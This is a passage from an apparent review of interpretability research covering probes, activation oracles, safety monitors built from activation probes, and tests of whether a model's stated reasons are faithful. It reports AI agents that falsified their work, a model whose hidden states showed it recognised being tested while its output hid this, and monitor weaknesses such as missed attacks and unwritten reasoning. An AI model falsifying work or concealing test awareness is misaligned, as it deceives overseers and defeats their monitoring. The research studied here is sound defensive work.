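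On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read depth from the hidden states moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67. Removing the depth directions from those states didn't reduce accuracy. But in the second layer, each closing bracket attended almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that single attention link, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

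They also used activation patching, which copies hidden states from a run on the correct input into a run on a corrupted one. Patching before the second attention block recovered essentially none of the correct answers, while patching just after it recovered all of them. Patching therefore locates the crucial step more precisely than removal does.

In this case, an attention weight was a far better guide than a probe to what the model used. This is partly because the task requires finding one earlier token, and the models had only two layers with one head each. Changing the depth directions within the queries and keys did affect where the second layer attended, so the model may read the information there without depending on it.

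Larger models show similar gaps between what a probe finds and what the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods recovered relations between broader and narrower concepts from all four models tested, but that in Qwen3 14B, changing the directions found often had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text, a probe can be equally successful at every layer while changes have their largest effect at layer 5.

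A probe for a property that the model uses may still rely on parts of the hidden state that don't affect the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behavior. Removing features that matched the direction and were also active on the tested texts changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often. The probe's weights helped to find the features that affected behavior, but weren't enough on their own to identify them.

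Probes are still useful despite these results. If a good probe fails to find a property, the model probably isn't using it at that layer in any simple form. If the probe succeeds, researchers have a specific direction to remove or replace, and they need that second experiment to show that the model uses the property.

### Models that describe hidden states in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, in which a language model takes another model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on more varied data and tested them on tasks unlike those in training. Training works as follows:

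1. Run the original model on a text and save some of its hidden states.
2. Insert them into the reader's input, followed by a question such as "What is the model trying to do?"
3. Adjust the reader so that it gives the correct answer a higher probability.

The difficulty is getting correct answers to train on. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe combines three sources. The first two are the LatentQA collection of conversations and a set of classification tasks with two possible answers. In the third, which needs no human labels, the reader receives hidden states from a stretch of web text and predicts the words before or after it.

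Researchers can test a reader by planting in a model information that the reader doesn't have. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model trained to play a guessing game where it gives hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. An activation oracle identified both the game and the word from the model's hidden states. The researchers also found that narrowly trained readers could handle quite different tasks, and that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the readers.

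This result doesn't quite show that the oracle read the secret from the model. If the hidden states also preserve the hints, the oracle could reconstruct the hints and guess "tree" from them, as a human player would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes these readings hard to evaluate.

### Answers the hidden state doesn't contain

Text inversion raises the same concern as probes that learn the task themselves, but in a much more serious form. Hewitt and Liang were concerned about a probe with 1,000 neurons, whereas an activation oracle is a whole language model that has learned grammar, geography and much else before it receives its first hidden state.

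Suppose a model is given the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and someone asks the oracle whether the model detects that the statement is false. The oracle can recover the sentence from the hidden states, detect the error itself and answer "yes". It would give the same answer even if the model had not detected the error. The answer might well be correct, but it would be based on information the oracle has about Australia.

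An oracle can also fill in missing information with a likely guess. Suppose a hidden state reveals only that the secret word is a plant, and the answer was "tree" in 60% of similar training examples. Training then rewards the oracle for giving "tree" a probability of 0.6, so it will usually write "The secret word is tree." A classifier would display the 0.6, but the oracle's sentence reads the same whether or not the hidden state contained the word.

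*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. The researchers wanted to compare against LatentQA but couldn't reproduce it from the released code and trained model, so they used a method that needs no training. It inserts an averaged hidden state from a scientific document into a prompt for the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt began "The following is a scientific abstract", the model continued with text that carried some information about the topic.

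The second prompt would make most language models write something that sounds like an abstract, with or without a hidden state. The researchers therefore measured whether the text resembled the source documents more than a baseline would predict, and found only a weak signal. Of the 500 outputs, 100 collapsed into repetition, and a reader judging the other 400 by fluency would have rated them too highly.

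*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations, hidden states from several layers and positions at once, text written by the original model, and a stronger signal when inserting the hidden states. These changes may make the answers more accurate, but they don't remove the confound. A useful control is to give a second reader only the text and ask it the same questions. If it does just as well, the hidden states have added nothing detectable.

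Beating that control would show that the hidden states contain something beyond the text, but not that the model acts on it. To check whether the model does, a researcher can test an oracle the same way as a probe. In the guessing game, the researcher could replace the part of the hidden state that seems to encode "tree" with the corresponding part for "river". If the oracle then reports "river" and the model starts giving hints about water, the oracle was probably describing something the model uses. If only the oracle's report changes, the secret was readable in that part of the hidden state, but the model was getting it from somewhere else.

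## Whether these readings help people and automatic monitors

A reading can be useful even if nobody has shown that it is faithful, meaning that the model relies on what the reading reveals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes shifting from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on practical problems and measuring progress with experiments. By that standard, a heat map or a probe is worth having if it leads to better decisions, which depends on who or what uses it.

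### People and heat maps

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun calls this kind of usefulness "utility" and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. In fact-checking, for instance, an explanation has utility if it helps people decide when to accept a model's verdict on a claim. People might find an explanation clear and convincing and still accept wrong verdicts.

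Akula and Zhu tested utility with 180 people from a university's pool of psychology participants, none of whom had a background in computer vision. They assigned each person at random to one of nine groups. Everyone first saw images of birds with the labels that the classifier VGG-16 gave them. Eight groups also saw explanations, each from a different method, and the ninth saw none. Participants then had to judge which images the classifier would get right, and the study scored them on two measures:

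- Justified positive trust is the share of the classifier's correct predictions that the person expected to be correct.
- Justified negative trust is the share of its wrong predictions that the person expected to be wrong.

The sum of the two indicates how well someone can tell when to rely on the classifier. On these measures, none of the five methods that produced heat maps differed significantly from giving no explanation. Two other methods did significantly better than the heat maps. One was TCAV, which estimates how much a human-named concept, such as stripes, contributed to a prediction. The other described how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

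On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the three other methods between 6.1 and 7.4. In another test, they rated the reliability of three networks of different quality after seeing explanations from each. All three networks had labeled the test images correctly, so participants could judge which was better only from the explanations. Heat maps again did no better than no explanation, while the other three methods helped.

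The study had about 20 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Akula and Zhu also give no figures for trust or reliance. The heat maps don't display attention weights, but TCAV does read a network's internals, because it represents each concept as a direction in a hidden layer. The study therefore counts more against presenting information as heat maps than against reading internals.

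A plausible map can raise trust without improving judgement. In an invented example, a model makes 100 predictions, half of them wrong. Without maps, someone trusts 35 of the correct predictions and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, so they judge 65 properly. With plausible maps, they trust ten more of each. They now trust 75 predictions instead of 55, but they still judge 45 + 20 = 65 properly.

This can happen whenever maps look as sensible for wrong predictions as for correct ones. In Yang and colleagues' image model, the map covered the right region in about two-thirds of genuine mistakes. An unfaithful map can also hide the cause of a mistake, as Pruthi and colleagues' misleading heat maps did for the graduate students who saw no sign of gender bias in them. Liao and Vaughan (2023) therefore say in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that users need appropriate levels of trust, which sometimes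 means less trust. For example, fewer students trusted the husky classifier after seeing LIME's explanations of its predictions.

Some researchers instead check whether a model attends to the same words or regions as people do. A close match makes an attention map more plausible, but it doesn't show that the map helps anyone judge the model. On the opinion texts in MPQA, crowd workers nearly always found supervised attention sensible, although it was a poor guide to which word mattered most. A mismatch may be more useful to a developer, as when the husky explanations highlighted snow where a person would have looked at the dog.

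### Probes that raise an alarm

A monitor checks a model as it runs and triggers a safeguard or a human review when something seems wrong, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). It needs a score that is usually high in harmful cases and low in harmless ones, and a threshold above which it raises the alarm. Its output doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning or convince anyone.

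Probes suit automatic monitoring because they reuse hidden states that the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts. In a made-up example, 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 8 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is −0.91, so the prompt looks harmless. The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result, which here is 8.

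They compared the probes with a monitor that gives the full text to a language model and asks for a verdict.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | Attacks missed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
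| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The selected probe did well on long prompts although it was trained only on short ones. The team combined all the test results into one error rate, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe's error rate was 2.64%, comparable to the language model's 2.04%, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

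When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. If, hypothetically, 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them if they were short, and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged request would therefore mostly block innocent users.

The usual solution is to have a slower monitor check the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every request. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

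Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar arrangement at Anthropic for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, one language model screened every exchange and another, which used about three times as much compute per exchange, checked the 10% or so that looked suspicious. If screening an exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the average total per exchange is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, 77% of it for screening. The final system screens with a linear probe instead and uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier version.

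In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those were presumably harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The company's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

These monitors remain vulnerable to people who try to defeat them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists three other challenges for wider use: catching most harmful content with few false alarms, locating the harm within a conversation, and building probes into the software that runs the model so that they can score every token without slowing it down.

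### Detecting deception by agents

Probes for deception can have a high AUROC but still miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. AUROC, a common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that sometimes falsified their work. The falsification probe's AUROC was 0.979. But with the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%.

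An agent may take dozens of turns on one task, and a monitor could raise a false alarm on any of them. If the chance of a false alarm were 2% on each of 50 independent turns, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. For this reason, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that researchers should measure false alarms per task.

In one of that paper's tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold chosen in advance. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. The researchers had required at least 40 positive cases, so they don't treat this test as conclusive.

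Another test had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold, too few for the researchers' procedure to set one. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would give no false alarms on 23 examples about 9% of the time, so a clean record would be weak evidence of a low rate.

The *AgentDecept* result also shows that a monitor can be useful without providing much information about the model being monitored. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read hidden states from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what the agents had done. Those states can't contain anything about Gemini's computation that is missing from the record. The probe therefore detects signs of falsification in the text, which is enough to raise an alarm. A monitor can rely on correlation alone if the correlation holds for the cases it is used on. The averaging probe failed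 on long prompts because the correlation did not hold there.

### Monitors for unwritten reasoning

A probe on another model's states can't detect reasoning that the monitored model doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, including monitors that read the model's own hidden states.

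Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent. They can catch problems that reading the model's output would miss, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one language model puts a hidden state into words and a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from those words. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's hidden states indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. Training rewards descriptions for how well the second model can rebuild the hidden state from them, not directly for being true, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other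 methods.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Explaining a single decision requires stronger evidence than raising an alarm. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and a probe finds "unstable income" in its hidden states. Even if the model rejects most applications with that reading, it may have rejected this one because of the applicant's debts. To find out, an auditor would have to change what the model represents about income and see whether the decision changes.

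Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, apply both standards to the explanations that language models write after giving an answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Use another language model to extract the concepts that the explanation presents as important.
2. Test each concept against the hidden states that the model computed on the way to its answer.
3. Calculate the share of the concepts that pass.

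For two-step questions, NeuroFaith tests whether a concept mentioned in the model's explanation is also present in its hidden states. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. If its explanation mentions Bergman, NeuroFaith translates hidden states from the relevant part of the model into text and looks for his name. The explanation counts as faithful if the name appears at least once.

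The last three columns of the table cover only questions that the model answered correctly. The "link" is the intermediate answer, such as Bergman.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation gives the right link | Right link found in hidden states | Explanation counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
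| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

NeuroFaith didn't find the right link in the hidden states for a third to a half of the correct answers. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes go straight from the film to the country. That is plausible, but the translation into text may also have missed some names. Conversely, finding "Bergman" shows only that the name was readable, so this version of the test has the same weakness as an ordinary probe.

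For sorting news articles and legal documents, they used a stricter test. They represent a concept as a direction c in the hidden states, subtract it in increasing amounts,

h′ = h − λc, with λ between 0 and 1,

and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. This tests whether the concept affected that particular answer, although subtracting c may also disturb other information that lies along the same direction.

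In six of eight comparisons, explanations were more faithful on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on legal documents, the averages were 53.0% and 31.6%. But explanations of wrong answers can also be faithful. On news articles, the 9-billion-parameter model's explanations averaged 96.0% for correct answers and 92.3% for wrong ones. An auditor would want faithful explanations of wrong answers because they show the bad reasons behind the mistakes.

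Running these tests on every answer would be slow, so Bhan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognize unfaithful explanations from hidden states. The probes' F1 scores ranged from 61.1% to 74.5%, which may be good enough to choose explanations for a person to review but is too low to reject any particular explanation. The probes were also trained on NeuroFaith's labels, including any wrong ones. Bhan and colleagues warn against making high-stakes decisions on the faithfulness score alone, and they want people to check critical steps such as concept extraction.
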